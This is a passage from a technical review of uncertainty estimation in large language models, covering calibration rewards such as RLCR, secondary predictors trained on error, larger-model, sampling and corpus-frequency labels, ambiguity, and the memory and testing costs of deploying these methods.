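Models do seem to have some private information about whether they can recall a fact, but most of the success of correctness predictors comes from recognising hard questions or from independent knowledge of the right answer. This is consistent with the limits of the correctness label. If another model can produce a score almost as well, the score reflects the question more than gaps in one model's training. The evidence comes from models with at most 72 billion parameters, and stronger models may have more of this private information. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' tests, the signal was most consistent in the largest model.

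### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to state its own confidence, so that it needs no separate predictor. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this encourages models to guess when they are uncertain. In Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes a confidence $q$ after its answer, and the reward subtracts the squared error of that confidence:

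$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected RLCR reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, where the reward is $p^2$. The model maximizes its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that probability as its confidence. Log loss would not work here because an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would receive 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would receive −0.19 on average. Under RLCR, the same two answers receive 0 and 0.25 on average.

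Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. They then tested the model on six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
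|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The classifier in the fourth row is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained on graded answers. RLCR did better on every measure except accuracy on HotpotQA, where the difference was under one point. Its lead in AUROC was largest on the unfamiliar datasets. Damani and colleagues suggest that writing out its reasoning about uncertainty may help the model. When the model skipped this step, its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 elsewhere.

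An average calibration error of 0.21 is still high, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. RLCR's Brier score (the mean squared error of the confidence) on the other datasets was also 0.21, slightly lower than the 0.25 that a constant confidence equal to its average accuracy of 56 percent would score. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored 0.46, so most of RLCR's improvement came from removing severe overconfidence and a smaller part from telling right answers from wrong ones.

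RLCR did less well in mathematics. After training on mathematics problems, it had the same calibration error as the separate classifier (0.10), but the classifier ranked answers better (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). A short round of supervised training beforehand raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 but lowered its accuracy on other subjects by about seven points. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on RLCR's idea and also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

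### When the base model changes

A correctness grade applies only to the version of the model that gave the answer. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7 to 63.0 percent. A predictor that takes only the question as input and was calibrated on the base model would still give an average confidence of about 0.40 after this training, which is 23 percentage points too low. If an update made the model worse at some topic, the same predictor would be overconfident there, which is the more dangerous error.

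A predictor that also takes the answer as input can partly adjust when the language model is retrained, because it can detect a better answer. A probe on hidden states has the additional weakness that retraining changes those states, so a direction that separated right from wrong answers in the old model may not do so in the new one.

Kapoor and colleagues foresaw this difficulty for any attempt to train a single model both to answer questions and to estimate its uncertainty, because the correctness labels change as the model learns. RLCR deals with it by grading new answers throughout training. Damani and colleagues think keeping up with a changing model may be one reason RLCR's confidence estimates transfer better. But the grading ends when training does, so later fine-tuning can make the stated confidence out of date too.

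Recalibration may repair part of the damage with little new data. When Xiao and colleagues moved their predictor from MMLU to TriviaQA, its AUROC matched that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105. Recalibrating it with 5 percent of the new dataset, or roughly 700 graded answers, lowered the error to 0.031. Recalibration could also correct for a general rise or fall in accuracy after an update, but it couldn't fix scores that now rank answers in the wrong order. If the old version was better at history than at mathematics and the new one is the reverse, a predictor that still ranks history answers higher needs to be retrained on newly graded answers.

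## Predictors trained on other substitutes for uncertainty

Grading answers as correct or incorrect does not separate the model's ignorance from ambiguity in the question. Researchers have tried four other labels for training a secondary predictor: the model's error minus an estimate of noise, the behaviour of a stronger or slower model, disagreement among sampled answers, and how often a fact appears in a large body of text. A developer can compute all four without knowing how uncertain the model ought to be, but each mislabels some kinds of question.

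### Error minus noise

Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has some loss, because outcomes vary. Any loss beyond that comes from the gap between the forecast and the truth. If $p^*$ is the true distribution and $p$ is the model's, the log loss splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{expected loss}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{excess risk}}$$

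*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, presents this as one of two main ways to define the two kinds of uncertainty, next to the entropy split used with Bayesian networks. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, turned it into a training method called Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction:

1. The finished model makes predictions for held-out examples, and a program records its loss on each.
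2. A second model learns to predict that loss from the input. Its output is $e(x)$.
3. The program subtracts an estimate of the noise, $a(x)$. The difference $e(x) - a(x)$ is the epistemic uncertainty.

The loss is observable, so the second step has real labels. The loss also captures mistakes that a posterior misses. Lahlou and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to two stretches of a curve with a gap between them. In the gap, the process's standard deviation was far too small to cover the true curve. A predictor trained on the process's errors gave more reasonable estimates.

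The weak point is the noise estimate. Suppose every chance of heads is equally common in a large collection of coins, and someone forecasts 0.5 both for coins with one head in two tosses and for coins with 100 heads in 200. The log loss of that forecast is exactly 1 bit on every toss, so a perfect error predictor outputs 1 for both groups. The average noise is 0.84 bits in the first group and 0.996 bits in the second. Subtracting the noise from the predicted loss gives 0.16 and 0.004 bits, the same as the mutual information from Bayes' rule. The whole difference between the groups therefore comes from the noise estimate, $a(x)$.

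Lahlou and colleagues describe three ways to get $a(x)$. If the outcomes contain no noise, $a(x)$ is zero. If the developer can observe several independent outcomes for the same input, their variance estimates the noise under squared error. For example, two tosses of a fair coin give a variance estimate of 0 when they agree and 0.5 when they differ, which averages to the true variance of 0.25. This method needs paired answers, which few text datasets contain.

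If neither option is available, the developer can set $a(x)$ to zero and treat the whole predicted error as epistemic. Lahlou and colleagues call this a pessimistic proxy and used it in some of their experiments. For a language model, it has the same problem as correctness grades, which can't distinguish the chambers of Congress example from the village churches example.

The model's own entropy does not work as an estimate of the noise when the model is well calibrated. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* explains that such a model's average loss equals its average entropy. Subtracting the entropy from the loss would therefore give zero on average, however much the model still had to learn.

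The basic method takes little computation because it needs only held-out labels and a second model. The losses used to train the second model go out of date as the first model learns, because the first model's loss on an example usually falls once that example joins its training data. For models that keep acquiring data, Lahlou and colleagues therefore test the current model on each new example before training on it. They also give the second model extra inputs, such as how densely the training data surround the new example, because the example alone didn't give reliable estimates.

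### Labels from a larger model

A stronger language model's predictions can substitute for the unknown true probabilities. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tests this with pairs of smaller and larger models, such as LLaMA with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. After the words "Vänern is the largest lake in", a small model may spread probability over several next tokens while a larger one puts almost all of it on one. After "Vänern is", both models spread it over many tokens, because many continuations are natural.

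The team ran both models over Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. They selected tokens for which the small model's entropy fell within a narrow band, for example between 2 and 3. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the large model's entropy was below about 0.2, and aleatoric if the large model's entropy fell within the same band as the small model's. They then trained a probe to predict the label from the small model's hidden states, so the large model was not needed after training.

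Without the narrow band, a probe could score well by predicting the small model's entropy, because the two models' entropies are strongly correlated. The team also balanced the preceding tokens across the two labels, since any model tends to be uncertain after a period. Linear probes still reached an AUROC above 0.9. Probes trained on Wikipedia scored above 0.8 on other kinds of text, such as code.

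These scores come from an easier task than real use. The main experiment left out the tokens that are hardest to classify, those for which the large model's entropy lay between the two ranges. It also included only tokens on which the small model was uncertain, so confident mistakes get no useful label.

A more serious problem is that the large model also has gaps in its knowledge. If neither model can predict which village has the older church, both have high entropy and the label is "aleatoric", even though a local historian could answer the question. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise to the labels, but the errors are concentrated on the rarest facts, where a warning would be most useful. The method also can't produce labels for the strongest available model, because there is no larger model to provide them.

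Ahdritz and colleagues' second method does not need a larger model. It puts a candidate next token after the prompt, then repeats the prompt. A model that lacks the fact should tend to copy the candidate, but if the prompt has many natural continuations, the model's prediction should stay spread across them. The score is the lowest entropy that any candidate produces, and each candidate requires another pass through the model. They describe the results only as non-trivial.

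### One-pass copies of a sampling model

A slow model that already estimates its uncertainty can also supply labels. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) used two such teachers. One was Laplace-LoRA, with 10,000 samples. The other ran a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on each question with 10 to 20 different prompts and weighted the results. The student was the same Mistral model with a new adapter and an output layer that gives Dirichlet parameters.

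For each training text, the teacher produces several sets of class probabilities, and the student learns to predict the Dirichlet distribution that makes those sets most likely. Unlike single outcomes, these sets can determine how wide the distribution should be.

The student's output layer limits how wide the predicted distribution can be. It keeps all the distribution's parameters above 1, so with two classes the widest distribution the student can approach is the uniform one, which has a mutual information of 0.28 bits. Four draws that give one class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 have a mutual information of 0.53 bits, so the student can't reproduce that much disagreement.

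The student ran 11 to 36 times faster than the teacher with several prompts and was about as accurate or slightly better. It usually had a lower calibration error too, though on YouTube comments the error rose from 0.031 to 0.097. Nemani and colleagues then trained on Amazon product reviews and tested how well each model recognised other kinds of text:

| Unfamiliar text | Teacher, epistemic (AUROC) | Student, epistemic (AUROC) | Student, total (AUROC) |
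|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| YouTube comments | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Yahoo questions | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty in every row, so the second-order output added little to the average prediction. The Yahoo scores are also hard to interpret because that task has ten classes and the Amazon task has two, so the range of the entropy differs regardless of what the model knows. The five-option error in the evidential fine-tuning code had a similar effect.

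A student that copies its teacher well is also confident where the teacher is wrongly confident. If every prompt leads to the same wrong label, the student learns a narrow distribution around that label. On the film reviews, however, the teacher was no better than chance and the student scored 0.82. Nemani and colleagues conclude that the gain can't have come from the teacher and attribute it to early stopping or to the Dirichlet output. Training makes the student match the teacher only on the training texts, so it may do better or worse than the teacher on unfamiliar ones.

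### Disagreement among sampled answers

Semantic entropy is the most common label of this kind. It is computed by sampling several answers to a question, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the entropy of the groups. If ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one, the entropy is 1.30 bits. If all ten have the same meaning, it is zero. Sampling ten answers to every user's question is slow, so researchers do the sampling only for a set of training questions and train a predictor to estimate the entropy. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) describes semantic entropy probes, which make this estimate from a model's hidden states.

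Tao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to express this kind of uncertainty in words. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions, grouped the disagreement among answers into five levels, and fine-tuned an adapter on 8,000 sentences with matching phrases such as "I believe" or "I'm not certain". On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, the AUROC of the model's wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73, about the same as sampling ten answers. On SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions, it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, compared with 0.75 for sampling. The calibration error on SimpleQA was still 0.755, so the model remained extremely overconfident.

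Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, first converted the entropy into a probability. They measured how widely a model's sampled answers spread in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and fitted a two-parameter curve that turns this spread into the chance of a wrong answer. This method needs correctness grades only to fit the curve. They then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, rewarding it for stating a number close to that probability. For comparison, they trained the same model on the grades directly, with a squared-error reward like the one in RLCR.

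| Training label | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, factual questions | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Correctness grades | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Calibrated entropy | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

Training on the entropy label gave much better calibration than training on grades, even on GSM8K's math problems, which weren't in the training data. It did not improve the ranking of right and wrong answers. Recalibrating the model trained on grades might have reduced the difference in calibration, but the comparison doesn't include a recalibrated version.

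*UALIGN* (Xue, Mi and colleagues, 2024) also compared the two labels. It trained one predictor of semantic entropy and one of the share of correct answers, both from the question alone, and gave their predictions to a model that learned when to answer and when to refuse. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, removing the predicted share of correct answers lowered the proportion of known questions it answered correctly from 70.7 to 67.5 percent. Removing the predicted entropy lowered it only to 70.2 percent, and slightly raised the share of questions that the model either answered correctly or rightly refused, from 43.7 to 44.3 percent. On questions from an unfamiliar dataset, removing the predicted entropy did more harm, lowering the two figures by 3.4 and 1.5 percentage points.

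All these methods assign low uncertainty to an error that the model repeats consistently. Calibrating the entropy doesn't fix this. If 15 percent of answers are wrong among questions on which all samples agree, the fitted curve assigns a 0.15 chance of error to each of those questions, which is correct on average but doesn't identify the wrong answers. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, cite semantic energy as one attempt to fix this. It uses the model's raw logits, which can differ between questions even when all the sampled answers agree.

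The opposite mistake occurs when disagreement is harmless. The table below applies the labels to questions from earlier sections. It assumes that the model splits its probability evenly in the first three rows, and that GPT-3 assigned its remaining 8 percent to the right answer about Jay-Z.

| Question | Error minus true noise | Label from a larger model | Entropy of sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
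| Name a chamber of Congress | 0 bits | Aleatoric | 1 bit |
| Which church is older (larger model knows) | 1 bit | Epistemic | 1 bit |
| Which church is older (larger model doesn't know) | 1 bit | Aleatoric | 1 bit |
| Jay-Z's age, wrong answer at 92 percent | 3.6 bits | Probably none | 0.4 bits |

The entropy label is highest where either answer is right and lowest where the model is confidently wrong. Only the error minus the true noise ranks the questions sensibly, and computing it requires knowing the true probabilities.

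### Corpus frequencies as true probabilities

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tried to supply those probabilities for questions with several right answers. They split the log loss in the same way, with the entropy of the true distribution as aleatoric uncertainty and the KL divergence as epistemic uncertainty. They estimated the true distribution by counting how often each answer is stated on Wikipedia.

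They started from two existing datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and built new versions named MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*:

1. A language model rewrote each question to ask for exactly one answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?"
2. It also picked a keyword from the question, and a program searched about 65 million passages of English Wikipedia for those that contained both the keyword and a listed answer.
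3. A second language model checked whether each passage really stated the fact. For each answer, it checked at most 1,000 passages.
4. The share of confirmed passages for each answer became its true probability. The team dropped any question with an answer that had no confirmed passages.

For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The finished MAQA\* dataset contains 468 questions, and the finished AmbigQA\* dataset contains 2,553.

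To estimate the model's own distribution, the team sampled 30 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and added up the probabilities in each group. They gave a probability of 0.01 to any listed answer that the model never produced, since a probability of zero would make the divergence infinite. They then measured how often an uncertainty score ranked two questions in the same order as the divergence did, on the same scale as AUROC.

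For comparison, they used 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, which they treated as having one right answer each. The noise is then zero, and the divergence is $-\log p(\text{right answer})$. A model that spreads its probability widely must have a high divergence. For example, if its top answer has a probability of 0.5, the right answer can't have more than 0.5, so the divergence is at least 1 bit. A concentrated prediction is usually right if the model's average loss is low. Entropy therefore works well as a measure of epistemic uncertainty on such questions.

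This reasoning fails when a question has several right answers. Tomov and colleagues proved that, for any prediction, the divergence is zero under one possible true distribution and large under another. So no function of the prediction alone can distinguish between questions like those about the chambers and the churches.

The team proved a similar result for ensembles. If each member puts all its probability on a different answer, mutual information is at its highest, but the average may still match the truth. The result depends on defining epistemic uncertainty as error. Four members that predict 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for a fair coin average to the correct 0.5, but a Bayesian would still call the ensemble uncertain about the coin.

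### Scores on ambiguous questions

The experiments used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (12 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (14 billion), each before and after instruction tuning. The table gives the range of scores across these six models. The ensembles combined either the three models before tuning or the three after it.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
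| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Entropy weighted by relevance | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Reaction to a suggested answer | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

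The fourth method uses the same idea as the larger-model team's test with repeated prompts. It was designed specifically for questions with several answers, but it did little better than plain entropy.

The probe results are the most relevant to secondary predictors, because the probes learned from the constructed divergences but still did poorly. A shortage of training data may explain part of this on MAQA\*, where each probe trained on only about 312 questions. But it can't explain the result on AmbigQA\*, where the probes scored lower than on TriviaQA despite having more training questions (about 1,700, compared with about 1,330).

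Tomov and colleagues describe the scores as close to random and conclude that no method significantly beats chance. Their additional experiments gave better results. When probes only had to decide whether the divergence was above or below 1 bit, they reached an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.69 on MAQA\* and 0.64 to 0.71 on AmbigQA\*, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 on TriviaQA. With a lower threshold, semantic entropy reached 0.78 on AmbigQA\* for the Gemma model. The team attributes the higher scores on AmbigQA\* largely to questions on which one answer has nearly all the probability. Entropy and ensembles did perform near chance on MAQA\*, but the probes kept a weak signal.

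Model size had opposite effects on the two kinds of question. From the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to the 27-billion-parameter one, the score of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. A small model often doesn't know any of the right answers and produces scattered guesses, so its entropy and divergence are both high. A larger model's entropy more often reflects the several right answers it knows. If this trend continues, entropy will be even less informative on ambiguous questions in today's largest models.

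### Whether frequency equals probability

These scores depend on the assumption that an answer's share of Wikipedia passages is its true probability. The team checked this by repeating the counts in two other collections of training text, RedPajama and the Pile. The distributions were close to the originals, and the scores for Gemma 3 hardly changed, except for a drop of about 0.05 on AmbigQA\* with the Pile. This suggests that the counts are stable, but how often people write about something needn't match how often it is the right answer. Wikipedia mentions Elsa from the film *Frozen* about twice as often as her sister Anna, yet both are equally correct if someone asks for one princess in the film.

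The team also added random noise to the estimated probabilities, which lowered the scores further. This test covers errors from small counts, but not a systematic difference between frequency and truth.

They argue on theoretical grounds that an ideal model with unlimited data would reproduce the distribution of its training text. They concede that no study has shown language models approaching this particular distribution. The argument also doesn't quite fit the labels, because they count only the answers listed as correct, while training text also contains false ones.

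A more basic objection is that the divergence penalises a model for always giving the same answer. Suppose a model always answers "oxygen" to the fire-triangle question. It is always right, but its divergence is about 3.1 bits, because heat and fuel get only the minimum probability of 0.01. With a minimum of 0.001, the divergence would be 5.5 bits. Instruction-tuned models often behave this way. Tomov and colleagues found that these models' entropy fell to zero on most questions and that their average divergence was higher than the base models'. This does no harm to a user who wants one correct answer, though the team considers it a failure to represent the true distribution.

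This objection doesn't affect the theorem about predictions, which doesn't depend on Wikipedia. The experimental scores are weaker evidence, particularly for instruction-tuned models, because they partly measure whether a model varies its answers as often as Wikipedia does. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) offers a benchmark with exact ground-truth uncertainty, which would remove the need to estimate probabilities from a corpus.

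### Ambiguity as a separate signal

Staliūnaitė and colleagues responded to these findings by predicting ambiguity separately. They tested how well six uncertainty scores predicted wrong answers, counting an answer as right if it matched any of the listed ones. Under this rule, a model that always answers "oxygen" makes no errors. The scores followed the error rate closely on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones, which agrees with Tomov and colleagues' results without relying on corpus frequencies.

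They then trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, and combined the two according to an ambiguity label. In a second design, they used the label to adjust a single predictor's score. Both true and predicted labels helped, and some uncertainty scores improved by more than 10 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking of errors. But ambiguity was hard to detect. A probe on Llama 3.1's hidden states identified ambiguous questions with an AUROC of up to 0.73 in AmbigQA, but only 0.56 in TriviaQA.

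Staliūnaitė and colleagues used a language model to label TriviaQA questions and classified about 16 percent as ambiguous. Tomov and colleagues had assumed zero noise for all TriviaQA questions, so the baseline they treated as unambiguous included some ambiguous questions.

The kind of ambiguity matters too. *MAQA* (2024), the study behind one of the two original datasets, found that uncertainty scores lost more accuracy on its own multi-answer questions than on AmbigQA's. Most AmbigQA questions have one answer once the wording is clear. For example, the term for mixing up the letters of a word is "dyslexia" or "anagram", depending on what the user means. In contrast, a question about the essential components of the fire triangle has three correct answers however precisely the user words it.

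*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) includes this difference in its decomposition of the loss by splitting the noise into a part that clarification removes and a part that remains. If half of the users mean dyslexia and half mean anagrams, the noise is 1 bit, and one follow-up question removes it. Naming a chamber of Congress also has 1 bit of noise, but a follow-up question doesn't reduce it. The paper concludes that only abstaining can avoid the remaining part. Abstaining would be a poor choice for the chamber question, because either answer is right and the loss comes entirely from not knowing which one the answer key contains.

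## What these methods require of a deployed language model

A company that runs a language model can change the model's weights. A customer who uses the model through an interface receives only its text and sometimes token probabilities, so has far fewer ways to estimate its uncertainty. The table orders the methods by how much they change the model. "Provider" means the company that runs the model, and "open-weight user" means anyone who has downloaded a model with public weights.

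| Change to the model | Examples | Access needed | Who has it | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining again | Bayes by Backprop, IVON, SNGP | Weights, pretraining data | Provider | Several passes, or one for SNGP |
| Fine-tuning all weights | SWAG, prior networks, RLCR | Weights, training data | Provider, open-weight user | Several passes for SWAG, little for the others |
| Adding an adapter | BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB, IB-EDL | Weights, activations, fine-tuning data | Provider, open-weight user | About ten passes, or one for IB-EDL |
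| Adding a module that reads hidden states | Probes, epinets, ETN | Activations, labelled or graded examples, logits for ETN | Provider, open-weight user | Very little |
| None, reads output probabilities | Sequence probability, temperature scaling, semantic entropy | Token probabilities, labels for temperature scaling | Also customers, if the interface returns them | None, or several answers for semantic entropy |
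| None, reads text only | Agreement among answers, stated confidence, a predictor built on another model | Prompts and answers | Anyone | Several answers, a few tokens, or one pass of another model |

Companies rarely publish their pretraining data, so usually only the provider can repeat pretraining, even for an open-weight model. An adapter can leave the model's answers unchanged. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, switch theirs on only while the model judges an answer it has already written.

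Two comparisons show how much an interface restricts the choice of method. *The Origins of Stochasticity* tested 16 methods on small open models that answered without written reasoning, but only seven on DeepSeek-V3, which the researchers used through DeepSeek's interface. The paper calls DeepSeek-V3 closed, although its weights are public and anyone with enough memory for its 671 billion parameters could have run the other nine methods. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 of its 19 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Several of the 16 use token probabilities, which OpenAI's interface provides. The other three need attention patterns or hidden states, which are not available through the interface.

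*The Origins of Stochasticity* also rates how much computation each method needs as low, medium or high, but it doesn't separate training from use. It rates probes that predict semantic entropy "high" because they need training, and it rates Deg, which compares several sampled answers to every question, "medium". A provider can train a probe once and then apply it to a million questions with hardly any extra computation, while sampling ten answers to each question means generating nine million extra answers.

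### The memory needed for ten draws

The attention layers of a transformer compute two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to find and combine information from earlier ones. A server keeps these vectors in memory in a key–value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model has 32 layers with eight key–value heads each, and each head stores 128 numbers for a key and 128 for a value. At two bytes per number, one token takes up

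$$32 \times 8 \times (128 + 128) \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}.$$

A text of 8,000 tokens therefore needs 1.05 gigabytes, in addition to 16 gigabytes for the weights.

Suppose the provider adds a Bayesian adapter to every attention layer and draws ten sets of weights. The hidden states differ from draw to draw, so each draw needs its own passes and its own cache, and the ten caches take up 10.5 gigabytes. A processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold the model's weights and the caches for about 61 ordinary conversations of this length, but for only six if each conversation uses ten draws.

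Running the draws one after another can save memory. Samplawski and colleagues did this in their benchmark, but their models only had to choose an option, so the program could discard each draw's cache after a single pass. When the program generates a long text and averages the draws at every token, it needs all ten caches again for the next token.

Sampling ten answers from fixed weights also takes many passes. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* that model calls account for most of the computation needed to compare answers, and that the small classifier that judges their similarity adds little. But the ten answers can share the cache for the prompt, because fixed weights give the same keys and values every time. How much this saves depends on the length of the answers. The table gives the size of the cache in gigabytes.

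| Method | 7,800-token prompt, 200-token answer | 1,000-token prompt, 7,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, fixed weights | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Ten answers, fixed weights | 1.28 | 9.31 |
| Ten draws, noise in every layer | 10.49 | 10.49 |
| Ten draws, noise in the last four layers | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| Ten draws, noise in the output layer only | 1.05 | 1.05 |

With a long prompt and short answers, sampling ten answers from fixed weights takes about an eighth of the memory needed for ten draws of the weights. The server processes 9,800 tokens instead of 80,000, but the difference in running time is smaller because servers process prompts much faster than they generate answers. The saving almost disappears for a model that generates 7,000 tokens of reasoning. The objection that Bayesian adapters need ten passes therefore applies nearly as strongly to sampling ten answers from fixed weights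 when the model reasons at length.

The last two rows of the table assume that all draws continue the same text. If only the output layer is random, every draw receives the same hidden state and the server needs one cache. The output layer of this Llama model has about 525 million weights, roughly 7 percent of those used in a pass. With an independent Gaussian on each weight, the program doesn't have to draw the weights at all. For a hidden state $h$, the logit of token $k$ is also Gaussian, with

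$$\text{mean} = \sum_j \mu_{kj} h_j, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_j \sigma_{kj}^2 h_j^2.$$

If two features have values of 3 and 1, and both weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the logit's standard deviation is 0.32. One more matrix multiplication gives the variances for the whole vocabulary, and the program can then draw any number of sets of logits.

Abbasli and colleagues make a similar distinction, rating Monte Carlo dropout as usable in certain layers of a large language model but full Bayesian networks as unsuitable. A Bayesian output layer is vulnerable to feature collapse. If earlier layers give an obscure church and a famous cathedral nearly the same features, the draws will disagree about both almost equally. This may be why the last-layer Laplace approximation in Shen and colleagues' image tests was hardly better than ordinary training at recognising when an image was unfamiliar.

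### Averaging at each token or over whole answers

A program with ten draws can average their predictions at every token to generate one text, or it can generate a separate answer from each draw. These two procedures can give different results. Suppose two equally plausible draws have learned different dates for the same event, so that one always generates "12 May" and the other always generates "30 June".

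Suppose one draw of the weights would write "12 May" and another "30 June". If the program averages their predictions at each token, "12" and "30" each have a probability of 0.5. If it picks "12", the first draw continues with "May", but the second continues with "June" because it places the event in that month, so each month also has a probability of 0.5. The program therefore writes each of four dates a quarter of the time, including "12 June" and "30 May", which neither draw would have written. If each draw writes a whole answer instead, only the two original dates appear.

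The Bayesian model average over whole answers also gives only these two dates. To get the same result token by token, the program has to weight each draw by the probability it gave to the text so far:

$$p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}, D) \approx \sum_s v_s\, p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}, w_s), \qquad v_s \propto \prod_{i<t} p(a_i \mid x, a_{<i}, w_s).$$

After "12", the weight of the June draw falls to zero and "May" gets a probability of 1. In long answers, this correction can let a single draw determine almost the whole average, which largely wastes the other nine passes. If one draw gives each token a probability 5 percent higher than another draw does, its weight is about 17,000 times as large after 200 tokens.

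Generating a whole answer from each draw of the weights avoids mixing dates from different draws in one answer. But the user still needs a single answer, and the uncertainty score isn't ready until the last draw has finished. One solution is to show the answer from the mean weights immediately and use the draws only for the score. Coscia and colleagues' adapter suits this arrangement because its mean can be part of the base weights.

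### Changing a model that is already in use

A method that changes a model's weights can make its answers worse. ScalaBL did so slightly on the largest Winogrande training set, and SNGP did so severely on RACE. A probe doesn't carry this risk because it doesn't change the answers.

The provider also has to repeat its safety and quality tests. If 3,000 test prompts produce no harmful answers, the provider can be 95 percent confident that the rate of harmful answers on such prompts is below 1 in 1,000, but only for the weights it tested. With a Bayesian model, every draw is a slightly different set of weights. If users see answers from random draws, the test has to use fresh draws as well, and the result applies to the average over draws. The server should also record the random seed of each draw, or engineers may not be able to reproduce a failure that a user reports.

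An update to the base model can make an adapter outdated, as it can a probe. Refitting an adapter took only minutes in Samplawski and colleagues' benchmark, so testing the refitted adapter may take more work than training it.

Even methods that use only text usually need an uncertainty threshold above which a program withholds an answer or sends it to a person. Bakman and colleagues tested how well such thresholds transfer to new questions. They used 500 labelled questions to set a threshold that should catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured the share of wrong answers it caught on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They repeated this for target shares from 0 to 1 and averaged the gap between the target and the result. The table gives this average for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

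| Method | Threshold set on TriviaQA | Set on Natural Questions | Set on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Sequence probability, corrected for length | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Agreement among answers (Deg) | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
| SAPLMA, a trained probe on hidden states | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| LARS, a trained predictor using token probabilities | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 |
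| The model's own verdict, P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |

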